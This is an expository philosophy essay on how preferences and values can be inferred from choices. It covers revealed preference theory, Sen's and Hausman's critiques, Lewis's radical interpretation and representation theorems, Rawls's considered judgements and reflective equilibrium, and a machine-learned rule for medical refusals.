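Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem applies to the kind of data economists actually have, a finite list of purchases with their prices. One basket is linked to another if the buyer chose it when they could have afforded the other. If the links never form a circle in which some basket cost strictly less than the one chosen over it, then there is a utility function for which every purchase was the best the buyer could afford, and the proof shows how to construct it. If the links do form such a circle, no utility function fits the purchases, assuming the buyer always has some use for a little more money.

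This is a striking result, because it turns a claim about something unobservable into a check that anyone can run on a pile of receipts. But the function it delivers is only one of many. Suppose that in another month Maria faces the same two sets of prices and spends 5 pounds each week, first on 3 rice and 1 beans, then on 1 rice and 3 beans. The basket she didn't buy would have cost 7 pounds each time, so nothing is inconsistent. With *r* for rice and *b* for beans, Afriat's recipe can yield either of these:

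U₁ = the smaller of (*r* + 2*b* − 5) and (2*r* + *b* − 4)

U₂ = the smaller of (*r* + 2*b* − 4) and (2*r* + *b* − 5).

Under both U₁ and U₂, each purchase was the best that 5 pounds could buy that week. But U₁ assigns 0 to the rice-heavy basket and 1 to the bean-heavy basket, while U₂ does the reverse. If a neighbour offered Maria either basket for free, we could not tell from her receipts which she would take.

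The theorem also doesn't show why a person chooses as she does. Maria's utility numbers would be the same whether she was buying food for her own dinner or for a food bank. Hausman's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* warns against treating utility as a kind of pleasure people get from what they choose. Utility marks an option's place in a ranking, so it cannot be the reason the option ranks there.

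Passing the test can also mean very little. If Maria divided her 5 pounds at random in each of the two weeks, she would break the axiom only if she spent less than a third of her money on the cheaper food both times. That would happen one time in nine, so a buyer with no preferences would pass eight times in nine. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, propose correcting for this with Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, which is the share of observed buyers who pass minus the share of all possible purchases that would pass. If every shopper in town faced Maria's prices and budget and passed, the theory would score 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. Beatty and Crawford find that this kind of adjustment can radically change how successful the theory looks.

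In a lecture summarised by the IFS, a London research institute, the economist Richard Blundell responds to two criticisms of the theory. The first is that it makes only vague predictions about people who pass its tests. The second is that when people fail, it doesn't help describe how they are irrational, or how far and in which direction their tastes are changing. He argues that newer methods answer both criticisms, and that economists can now put tight limits on how demand will respond to a change in prices. Those limits help forecast sales of beans, but they don't help settle whether Maria was being generous.

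### Sen's apple

Under the weak axiom, an observer can find inconsistency in the choices alone. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that this view is confused, and that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

His example is a guest at a dinner table. When the fruit basket holds one apple, she takes nothing. When it holds two, she takes one. Call taking nothing *x*, taking the first apple *y* and taking the other apple *z*, and write C for what she chooses from a given menu:

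C({*x*, *y*}) = {*x*} and C({*x*, *y*, *z*}) = {*y*}.

She took *x* once and *y* once, although both were available each time. This violates the weak axiom and most of the other standard conditions, but her behaviour isn't odd, because she likes apples and thinks it rude to take the last one.

Sen also describes a case in which the menu changes what a person believes. As Bossert and Suzumura (2008) retell it in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He would never take the cocaine, but the offer puts him off the tea because of what it suggests about the host. Maria's purchases of rice and beans might have a similar explanation. If she takes a high price as a sign of quality, it makes sense for her to buy more of whichever food is more expensive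 that week, but the receipts alone would never show that reason.

The natural defence is to describe the options more carefully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, so the guest never reversed her preference. But redescribing options this way can make any choices consistent, so no behaviour could fail the test. Hausman imagines Jack, who prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. His preferences are no longer circular if "*x* when the alternative is *y*" and "*x* when the alternative is *z*" count as different options. Hausman cites the philosopher John Broome's remedy, which is to distinguish two outcomes only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out arbitrary redescription, but it requires a view about which differences are worth caring about, and we cannot get that view by observing Jack's choices.

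Bossert and Suzumura repair the theory more formally by adding a list of norms, each of which forbids a particular option on a particular menu. The chosen option must be at least as good as every option the norms allow. The guest passes if the list forbids taking the only apple. But the method works with any list, so it cannot determine which list to use. Every chooser would pass with a list that forbade everything except what that person chose. Whoever applies the method has to know the norm beforehand or find evidence for it.

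Sen is right, then, that choices are consistent or inconsistent only under some description of the options, and that the choices don't determine the description. But choices can still be evidence about politeness. We could see whether the guest also leaves the last biscuit, and whether she eats the last apple when she is alone. A revealed preference theorist can use these observations, but only after thinking to test for manners.

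### Romeo's mistake

Hausman's view that nobody can infer preferences from choices alone is also an objection to revealed preference theory. He has long made this objection, and in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) he concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. His most vivid example comes from Shakespeare. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead in her tomb and takes poison. She has actually drunk a potion that imitates death, so he could have eloped with her. If choice defines preference, Romeo preferred dying to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd.

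A defender could accept the result and call it a matter of terminology, using "preference\*" as a technical word for whatever ranking fits a person's choices. Romeo then had a preference\* for death, and because he made no choices after dying, none could violate the weak axiom. Hausman replies that economists are free to define such a word, but they don't use it. For example, shares in private prisons rose sharply after Donald Trump won the presidency, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing them. To explain this, economists have to mention investors' beliefs about the prisons' future and their preference for higher returns. Investors can choose which shares to buy but not what return they earn, so none of their choices directly reveals that preference.

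Game theory also relies on preferences between outcomes that a person never gets to choose between. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and she decides whether to accept. He most wants to be accepted, but he would rather not propose than be refused. To predict whether he will propose, we need to know which answer he expects and how he ranks her two answers, even though he can't choose between them.

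Some theorists therefore define preferences by what people would choose if they could. This definition covers Darcy's case again, but it gives up the theory's main attraction, since nobody can observe a choice that never takes place. Hausman asks how King Charles would decide whether the United States stays in NATO, if it were up to him. If he had a blue button that kept the country in and a red one that took it out, we still couldn't predict which he would press without knowing what he thought the buttons did.

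This exchange goes to Hausman. A theory that hoped to do without unobservable states of mind cannot treat beliefs as a detail.

### Thoma's reply and the case against it

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter but argues that the objection shows only that economists need a "limited mentalism" about options. They should describe Romeo's options as he saw them, which were dying and living without Juliet. His choice to die then correctly shows that he preferred dying to living without her. Economists need his beliefs to describe the options, but his preference can still be nothing more than his choice.

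Beck quotes her two rules for describing a menu. The description must agree with the person's beliefs about the options, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other. It must also include any feature the person perceives that would affect their choice. These rules also handle the case of Sen's guest. Whether an apple is the last one affects whether she takes it, so "the last apple" goes on the menu as a separate item, and an observer can discover that this matters to her by refilling the basket and watching. Read literally, though, the second rule may require too much detail. Jack's choice of *x* depends on the alternative, so the alternative would go into the description too, and his circle would disappear again.

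Hausman responds with an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Two men eat at the same pizzeria. One likes it best, while the other would rather be at a rival restaurant that he wrongly believes is closed. Under Thoma's proposal, they chose from different menus, so they didn't make the same choice, and nobody watching them walk in could have known this. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* concludes that her proposal makes choices unobservable without information about beliefs. Finding out what the second man believes would usually involve assumptions about what he wants, which reintroduces mental preferences. Thoma can answer that finding out people's beliefs is not the economist's job.

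How much this damages the view depends on why someone holds it. The damage is serious if they hold it because choices are publicly observable. It does little harm to Thoma's own case, which is that the view covers many kinds of chooser without needing a theory of how each one decides. Hausman accepts Guala's argument that committees, animals and robots can have preferences too, so he limits his own account, on which preferences are mental evaluations, to human beings.

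Thoma also challenges the view that preferences are attitudes. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A consistent ranking has to cover coffee with a meeting, coffee without one, tea when the milk is running low, and so on. She doubts that people have attitudes to options this detailed, since on the morning without a meeting she just wanted coffee. Hausman replies that her actual choices are no more detailed than her attitudes. She only drank coffee one day and tea the next, and even months of such records would not let an observer predict what she would drink on a morning when she had a sore throat.

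Beck suggests instead that a preference could be whatever in a person selects between options, conscious or not. This is a form of *functionalism*, which identifies a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the broader position that preferences, like electrons, are real although nobody can observe them. A functionalist can leave the mechanism unexamined, as Thoma wants, and still hold that there is one.

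We can see the difference if we watch Thoma only on days without meetings. A ranking that always puts coffee above tea accurately summarizes the choices we observe, but it is false as a claim about what produces them, and it will wrongly predict her choice on the morning of her next meeting.

Beck also argues that Thoma's rule about features relies on motives without calling them that. Being the last apple makes a difference to the guest because she cares about it, so anyone who follows the rule is collecting information about what she cares about. Thoma can fairly reply that an observer can learn that a feature matters without learning why. Neither side gains much on this point, because both would gather the same evidence and write the same menu.

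Beck's argument about causes is stronger. Someone who chooses coffee over tea will usually also choose a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If preferences were just choices, one choice would have to cause the other. But if we pushed her hand towards the tea, she would still want the coin toss for coffee. To change both choices, we would have to change something that causes them, such as how much she likes coffee. Little's map and Vredenburgh's larger patterns offer a kind of explanation, but they don't identify what we would have to change to make a person choose differently.

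Philosophers still disagree about whether economics needs that sort of explanation, and about how finely to describe a person's options. A forecaster may be able to ignore causes as long as circumstances stay much the same, but someone who wants to know what a person values usually can't. In another of Guala's examples, which Beck takes up, Tony and Vince both refuse to give money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to contribute and is sorry that the fair won't happen, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. If the neighbours began to give, Tony might join in but Vince would not, and their choices would then show that they value the fair differently. Tony's regret is evidence of that difference even before anyone gives.

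## The view that values are what best makes sense of a person

To a revealed preference theorist, Tony's regret about the Christmas fair is at most a clue to what he would choose if his neighbours gave. *Interpretationists* treat it as direct evidence of his values. They hold that a person's values are those in the best overall account of that person, which covers what he does, says and feels, what he has seen, and what he believes. They can accept Hausman's point that nobody can infer preferences without information about beliefs, because they attribute the two together.

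### Karl and his interpreter

The standard thought experiment comes from David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974). An interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light reaches his eyes, and what his body would have done in other circumstances. But the interpreter doesn't yet know what Karl believes, wants or means by his words, and has to work out all three.

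Nobody could really do this, but Lewis uses the story to ask what makes it true that Karl wants one thing rather than another. He assumes that the physical facts settle the matter as far as anything does. If they leave two accounts of Karl equally good, the interpreter hasn't missed anything, and Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the accounts differ.

The problem grew out of an earlier one about translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who hears a stranger say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Lo, a rabbit" fits the stranger's behaviour, but so does "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", because the two always occur together. Quine's student Donald Davidson added beliefs to the problem. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argues that an interpreter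 can't know a speaker's beliefs in detail before understanding the language, so must work out beliefs and meanings together. In Lewis's example, Karl's word for a lion is "Ionlay". If he shouts it at a large dog, either the word also covers dogs or he has mistaken the dog for a lion. If he then walks over and pats it, we may also have to revise our view of what he fears.

Lewis lists six constraints on a good account of Karl. Four concern his language, and the other two are the main constraints on his beliefs and desires.

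Under *rationalization*, the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a sensible thing to do at that moment. Lewis spells this out with expected utility, the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable Karl thinks each one is:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*).

Of all the things Karl could have done, the one he did should come out highest, or equal highest.

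Under *charity*, we should represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to believe and desire. Lewis prefers to assume that Karl learns from evidence roughly as we do and has roughly our basic values, rather than crudely attributing our own opinions and tastes to him. We then attribute to him the beliefs we would have reached from his evidence, including any mistakes, and the desires we would have had given those beliefs. The match is only approximate because upbringing also shapes people. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

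### How changing a belief changes a value

Maria turned down 200 pounds to keep one dinner promise and broke another for 5,000. Suppose that all she minds about cancelling is the risk of hurting her friend. Let *p* be the probability she gives to her friend being hurt, and *h* the amount she would give up to avoid hurting her for certain. If both stay the same from one dinner to the next, rationalization requires

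£200 < *p* × *h* < £5,000.

If Maria thinks her friend is likely to be hurt, with *p* at 0.8, then *h* lies between 250 and 6,250 pounds. If she thinks this is unlikely, with *p* at 0.1, then *h* lies between 2,000 and 50,000 pounds. Both accounts make her choices sensible, but under the second she may care about her friend's feelings eight times as much.

Charity helps us choose between them because it requires us to consider Maria's evidence. If the friend had talked about the dinners for weeks, we would have expected her to be hurt, so we should assume Maria expected this too. But if the friend had cheerfully cancelled their last three dinners herself, we should assume Maria thought hurt was less likely, and therefore that she cared much more about her friend's feelings.

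An interpreter can also use what Maria would have done had she seen or heard something different. Edward Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis, gives the example of Karl, who fears clowns. Karl may be disposed to run from red noses and silly shoes even if the circus never comes to town, and that disposition is part of what it is for him to fear clowns. Similarly, how Maria would respond to a call for help if nobody knew she had heard it is evidence about her, even if she never hears one.

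### What a representation theorem promises

Afriat's theorem shows how to construct a utility function from a person's consistent purchases. For decisions under uncertainty, a *representation theorem* shows that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, or axioms, there are probabilities and utilities on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. It seems that an interpreter who knew all her preferences could then calculate both what she believes and how much she wants each thing.

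Lewis and Davidson both drew on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which uses a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In this theory, people rank propositions, which we can think of as pieces of news. One axiom requires Maria to rank the news consistently. Another requires that if two pieces of news can't both be true, learning that one or the other is true ranks between them. Given these and some more technical axioms, we can represent the value of any piece of news as the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

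The theorem doesn't show that only one set of numbers will work. Suppose Maria has cancelled dinner and is waiting to hear how her friend took it. Here are two accounts of her state of mind, both of which set the utility of no news at 0.

| How the friend took it | First account: probability and utility | Second account: probability and utility |
|---|---|---|
| Warmly forgave her | 1/4 and 4 | 1/2 and 2 |
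| Didn't mind either way | 1/4 and 0 | 1/4 and 0 |
| Was hurt | 1/2 and −2 | 1/4 and −4 |

Maria ranks every piece of news about her friend in the same order on both accounts, including mixed news such as "she forgave you or didn't mind", because probability times utility comes to 1, 0 and −1 in both columns. But on the first account, she thinks her friend is twice as likely to be hurt as to forgive her, and finds hurt half as bad as forgiveness is good. On the second, she thinks hurt is half as likely as forgiveness and finds it twice as bad as forgiveness is good. So we couldn't tell which account is right even if we knew her preferences perfectly.

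In general, we can multiply each probability P by 1 + *c*U and divide each utility U by the same amount, for any *c* that keeps the probabilities positive. The table uses *c* = 1/4. Mathematicians call this a fractional linear transformation, and Jeffrey's numbers are unique only up to such a change, as Elliott notes in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (2021). Frank Ramsey's and Leonard Savage's theorems make stronger assumptions, which let them fix a single set of probabilities. They also fix the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

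### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) examine those assumptions in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*. They address philosophers who hold that the physical facts about a person fix her beliefs and desires, and who use decision theory to show how. They argue that every existing theorem falls short of what these philosophers need in at least one of three ways.

Bolker and Jeffrey's theorem underdetermines the interpretation, as it did with Maria's news. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, Karla compares the hope that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career with the hope that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. She may well have a definite opinion about which is likelier, but her preferences are compatible with either opinion. For Davidson, this also makes it uncertain what her sentences mean. He wants to assign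 meanings that make most of the sentences Karla holds true come out true, but if we don't know how confident she is in each sentence, we don't know which ones she holds true.

Savage's theorem removes this freedom but doesn't apply to ordinary people, because it requires Karla to have preferences about "constant acts", which produce the same consequence whatever happens. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that two such acts are enough, but even this requirement is demanding. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity, she would need a preference about an act that has the same result whether the meteorite hits or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No such act is possible, and it would be odd to say that Karla has no beliefs or desires until she has an opinion about one.

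Other theorems need *inaccessible* information. James Joyce supplements Jeffrey's theory with facts about which propositions a person thinks more likely. This makes the probabilities unique, but the added facts are about her beliefs, which the interpreter is supposed to work out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if it's beef. We can offer her a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but no choice we could offer would show which conditional she would rather have true.

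Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that a better theorem will be found. The axioms have to be weak enough for any ordinary person to satisfy, and such weak axioms determine only the products of probability and utility. They admit that they haven't proved a suitable theorem impossible, but they call it foolhardy to expect one.

### Elliott's defence of Lewis

Elliott replies that Lewis never relied on a representation theorem in this way. A person can fit Jeffrey's decision theory without meeting every axiom of the theorem, since some axioms are needed only for the proof. Lewis also did not think that people are perfectly rational. In his view, our ordinary understanding of one another leads us to expect only that people will be rational enough to make sense. Most importantly, he never claimed that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires. He also used a person's evidence and assumptions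 about what it is reasonable to believe and want.

Elliott also objects to the first step of the procedure, inferring preferences from choices, with an example that counts against revealed preference theory too. Karl is cycling down a path when another cyclist comes towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and least of all to stop. If he couldn't change lanes, a revealed preference theorist would expect him to carry on. But Karl would first have to learn that he couldn't change lanes, and he might then suspect that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. His choice between the two remaining options would reflect his new beliefs and not the preferences he has now.

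This defence succeeds as a reading of Lewis, but it doesn't remove the underdetermination. Elliott (2021) argues that even someone's complete history of evidence and behaviour, together with what they would have done given other evidence, leaves their beliefs and desires badly underdetermined. He imagines a person, Karl, and three ways the world could be that don't differ in anything Karl does or senses. One account of Karl assigns them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9, while another assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. The probability-weighted average value is 7 on both accounts, so they predict the same behaviour whatever Karl goes on to see.

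Maria might, for example, care about what her friend feels and never shows, or she might care only about what her friend says and does in front of her. Both accounts could fit everything she would ever do if we suitably adjust the beliefs we attribute to her. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention an extreme case from the philosopher Robert Williams, in which an interpreter takes a person to be indifferent to everything outside their immediate surroundings and to doubt that any of it happens.

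In later work that Elliott collects, Lewis's remedy is to favour whichever account attributes more reasonable attitudes. This counts against accounts on which people have a basic craving for a saucer of mud or assume that the world stops at the end of the street. That seems right for Williams's case. But, as Elliott concedes, Lewis said little about what counts as reasonable and gave hardly any argument that such rules would narrow down the accounts far enough.

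### Is the leftover indeterminacy real?

An interpretationist can accept that several accounts of a person are equally good and that nothing in the person settles which is right. Lewis gives the example of a compulsive thief, whose desires are confused. Suppose the thief steals scarves and throws them in a bin on the way home. If we say that he wants the scarves, we can't explain why he throws them away, and if we say that he doesn't, we can't explain why he steals them. No account fits perfectly and several fit equally badly, so there may be no fact about whether he wants the scarves.

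Maria's case is different, because both accounts of how she feels about the cancelled dinner fit her preferences perfectly. Davidson compares disagreements between good interpretations to the difference between Fahrenheit and Centigrade, but whichever of two days is hotter in Fahrenheit is also hotter in Centigrade. The two accounts of Maria differ on whether she expects her friend to be hurt or to forgive her. If she has been dreading the phone call all afternoon, it's hard to believe she has no view about how her friend will react.

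Lewis would agree that this can't be the end of it. He wrote that if anyone proved that two quite different accounts could perfectly satisfy all the known constraints, they would have proved that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He presents this as a credo. Anyone could defend any theory of interpretation by promising more constraints, but the promise is reasonable when we can say what the missing constraint might look like. A good candidate is the way dread normally relates to expectation. An interpreter who knew this could use Maria's dread to choose between the two columns of the table, although neither contains anything about her feelings.

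Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, conceded that he had been wrong to interpret Karl in isolation and added a constraint. If one pocket calculator is defective, we still interpret its internal states by what those states do in other calculators of that model. In the same way, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that makes most people seek it, even if he never seeks it himself. This gives the interpreter more evidence, but it also changes the view. If Maria helps her neighbour only when somebody is watching, but the state that moves her leads most people to help unobserved, then on this view she does care about her neighbour, even though an account of Maria alone would make more sense without that concern.

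### Whose values does charity put in?

Lewis saw that an interpreter who attributes to Karl the desires he ought to have relies on their own view of what those are. He imagines the objection "But that's only our opinion!" and replies, "Yes. Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why two interpreters with different opinions should reach the same result. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would each interpret Karla charitably and reach different conclusions.

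Davidson held that we can make sense of other people only by fitting them to some degree into our own scheme of beliefs and evaluations, as Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004). Even a disagreement about values requires common ground, since two people who shared no values could not be disagreeing about the same thing. Davidson denied that this makes interpretation subjective. An interpretation would be distorted only if it departed from what the person's desires are really like, and he thought we have no conception of what those desires are really like apart from the best interpretation anyone could give.

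How much this view requires an interpreter to assume about someone depends on how many values people have to share. In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer argues that Davidson's reasoning supports agreement only on a limited range of fairly basic values, the ones we must attribute to someone to see them as acting for reasons at all. Davidson considered questions of fairness, justice and social welfare far removed from these basic values, and expected people to disagree about them. So we can assume that Maria would rather not be in pain, but not that she shares our view of what friends owe each other.

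In most cases charity only provides a starting assumption, as the observers' own preferences did when they watched the dictators. An interpreter who would never break a promise for money first assumes that Maria wouldn't either, and drops the assumption when she signs the contract. But when two accounts fit everything Maria does and would do, no further choice can correct the starting assumption, and the interpreter's idea of a reasonable person determines which account he accepts. If he thinks that nobody sensible worries about feelings a friend never shows, he will conclude that Maria doesn't worry about them.

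## The view that principles are implicit in considered judgements

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) tries to spell out in advance the idea of a reasonable person that interpreters fall back on. He describes the kind of person whose verdicts on other people's disputes deserve trust, collects those verdicts, and looks for principles that would produce the same verdicts. The principles would then be implicit in the judgements, even if none of the judges could state them.

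Rawls would start by asking someone with nothing to gain whether Maria's friend or her client had the better claim to her evening. He would not start from Maria's choice of the contract over dinner, because she had a financial stake in it.

### Whose verdicts count

A competent judge has at least normal intelligence and knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world, as well as the facts of the case. The judge relies on evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for their own prejudices. The judge also understands the interests in conflict, from experience or by imagination, and weighs each as carefully as if it were their own.

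Rawls describes competent judges without referring to what they decide or which principles they hold. He wants to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to apply it without thinking about it. If he had defined competent judges as people who apply that principle, the argument would be circular. We could conclude that every competent judge puts promises above money just by refusing to call anyone else competent. He objects on similar grounds to ideologies, which reserve moral insight for one race or class.

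Even a competent judge can decide badly when frightened or misinformed, so Rawls sets seven conditions that a verdict must meet to count as a considered judgement.

| Condition | Rawls's reason |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for the verdict | Fear gets in the way of justice |
| The judge does not stand to gain from it | So does partiality |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one | People have had a chance to reflect on such problems |
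| The judge has looked into the facts and heard all sides | Without the facts, only luck produces a just decision |
| The judge feels certain | Verdicts that seem right are more worth studying than ones that confuse even the judge |
| Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way | We can't be confident in a verdict on which competent people disagree |
| The judge does not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles | Otherwise the verdict can't test those principles |

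The last condition also guards against circularity. If a judge works out which option would produce the most happiness before giving any verdict, her verdicts will fit the principle of maximising happiness, but only because she used it to reach them. Rawls still allows a judge to investigate at length, think through the consequences, and even use a common-sense rule such as "keep your promises", as long as no systematic set of principles determines the answer.

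### Explication

In a considered judgement, a person decides only that, given the facts, one interest should take priority over the others, without giving reasons. An *explication* of a group of judgements is a set of principles that any competent person could deliberately apply to the same cases to reach the same verdict in each. It fails if it contradicts a considered judgement or does not cover one. It should also be simple, because we gain nothing from a separate principle for each case.

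Rawls illustrates this with the Inquisition, which persecuted heretics because it believed their teaching sent other people to hell. One of his principles allows us to deny a person's claim only if we have evidence that meeting it would directly and substantially interfere with somebody else's. The inquisitors had no such evidence, so by this principle the persecution was wrong, as almost everyone now agrees. Another of his principles is a presumption in favour of every claim until someone gives a good reason against it, which also rules out the opposite policy of punishing people for believing anything they can't prove.

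Rawls insists that an explication is not a theory of what causes the judgements. The judges may be perceiving moral facts or expressing emotions they absorbed in childhood, and the same principles could fit their verdicts either way. He claims only that the principles could cause the verdicts, since someone who adopted them would reach the same ones. He can leave psychology out because he thinks the objectivity of ethics depends on whether there is a reasonable method for settling moral questions, not on where moral judgements come from.

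An explication is therefore like Little's map of England, which shows how the terrain fits together but not what formed it. So "implicit" means less than it seems to. A principle may reproduce all of a judge's verdicts about broken promises without having played any part in her thinking, and she may depart from it in an unfamiliar case.

### Letting principles correct judgements

Rawls sets four tests for a principle, and fitting the verdicts is only the first. Competent judges should also come to accept the principle after open discussion, and it should help to settle cases on which people now disagree. The fourth test is whether people will keep the principle and reject a judgement that contradicts it. For example, people often blame others for traits that those others would have had regardless of their choices. When someone points out that this conflicts with a principle they accept, many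 decide that they were wrong to blame.

Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila (2013), in *The Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls*, classify the 1951 method as basically *foundationalist*, meaning that the judgements support the principles and need no support from them. The fourth test is an exception. They find the beginnings of a different method in Rawls's 1955 essay "Two Concepts of Rules". There he starts from two conflicting views of punishment, that it should prevent harm and that it should give offenders what they deserve, and modifies both until they are consistent.

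In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls made this kind of revision central and called the result *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines the method as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in light of relevant argument and theory. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2017) gives the example of someone considering the principle that lying is always wrong who judges that a particular lie would not be. Daniel was in this position when he lied to protect his friend's confidence. He could add an exception to the principle, or he could decide that he should have kept the secret some other way. He would then check the result against other cases and adjust again.

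Considered judgements no longer have to be about particular cases. "It is wrong to discriminate by race" can be one, and Rawls calls such convictions provisional fixed points because even they could change. The ban on consciously applying principles can't be kept in its old form, since anyone who revises a judgement to fit a principle is applying that principle. The revised judgement is then no longer independent evidence for the principle. If Daniel changes every verdict that conflicts with "never lie", his verdicts will agree with it, but their agreement won't show that the principle is right.

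How much a person's judgements can change depends on whether the equilibrium is narrow or wide. Suppose Walter thinks that a family's farm should go to the eldest son, and so should its shop, but that parents should divide their savings equally. He isn't sure about the family's rental cottage. To reach a *narrow* equilibrium, he looks for a principle that fits the views he already has, with minor corrections. "Businesses go to the eldest son and everything else is shared" would do, once he has decided whether the cottage is a business. To reach a *wide* equilibrium, he also has to consider rival principles, such as that a child's sex should make no difference, and the arguments for them. He has to consider his other relevant beliefs too, including his belief that daughters can't run farms. He may end up abandoning the judgements he started with.

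Rawls thought that moral philosophy should seek wide reflective equilibrium, though nobody could consider every principle and argument. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, quotes T. M. Scanlon's worry that the wide method is almost empty, because it tells us only to weigh the arguments for all possible views on their merits. The handout also questions the criteria for which judgements to include. People may recognise a serious wrong better when they are outraged than when they are calm, and excluding judgements from which the judge stands to gain is unfair to egoists, who think that people should pursue their own interests.

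### A rule learned from four patients

Rawls believed there was no mechanical way to discover principles. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) used a computer to discover them for one kind of dilemma. A doctor recommends a treatment and a competent adult patient refuses it. The doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The team, an ethicist and two computer scientists, scored both options on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Scores on the first two range from −2, a serious violation, to +2. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

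The program then learned from four cases on which the team believed ethicists agree. Each number below is the score for trying again minus the score for accepting.

| Patient | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Agreed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | 4 | 4 | −3 | Accept |
| Refuses medicine that would ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0 | 2 | −2 | Accept |
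| Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | 2 | 2 | −2 | Try again |
| Refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, apparently out of depression | 0 | 4 | −2 | Try again |

The team used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules covering all the correct examples it receives and none of the incorrect ones. The correct examples were the four verdicts, and the incorrect ones were the same verdicts reversed. With *h*, *g* and *a* for the three columns of numbers, what the program learned about when to try again comes to this:

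try again if *a* ≥ −2, and either *h* ≥ 1 or *g* ≥ 3.

In words, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either any harm to the patient or a severe loss of benefit.

The scoring scheme allows 18 kinds of case. Anderson and Anderson (2009) report in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that the rule also gives the right answer in the other 14. In one of them, a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, but this time he risks only mild complications. Here *h* is 2, *g* is 2 and *a* is −3, so under the rule the doctor should accept his refusal, and medical ethicists would agree.

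That test is easy, because if the doctor should respect such a refusal when the patient will die, she should surely respect it when he will be only slightly ill. Twelve of the 14 answers follow from the training cases in this way, provided that doing better on a duty never counts against an option. Only the other two go beyond the training cases. In these, the refusal is not fully autonomous, and the patient risks some harm or severe harm but has no other benefit to lose.

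One of those two shows that another rule could easily have fitted the same four patients. Suppose a woman refuses a dressing for a small burn because of a false rumour about the brand. She will probably get a mild infection, and the dressing would do her no other good, so *h* is 2, *g* is 0 and *a* is −2. Under the learned rule, the doctor should try again. Under a rival rule, the doctor should try again only when the refusal is not fully autonomous and *h* and *g* add up to at least 4. The rival rule also matches all four training verdicts, but under it the doctor should accept the woman's refusal.

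Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of dividing up the cases would fit, and that their program favours rules that restrict as few duties as possible. In this example, the ethicists' verdict on the fifth patient decides between the two rules. Once the ethicists have judged all 18 kinds of case, any rules that fit their judgements must agree within the scheme, though they can still differ on anything it leaves out, such as a patient whose refusal puts other people at risk.

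The scores also depend on moral judgements. Suppose a patient refuses a painkiller because of a false rumour. If we count a night of pain as a harm, the rule requires the doctor to try again. If we instead count relief as a benefit, the patient's scores match those of the patient with the virus, and the rule requires the doctor to accept the refusal. The program can't determine which description is right.

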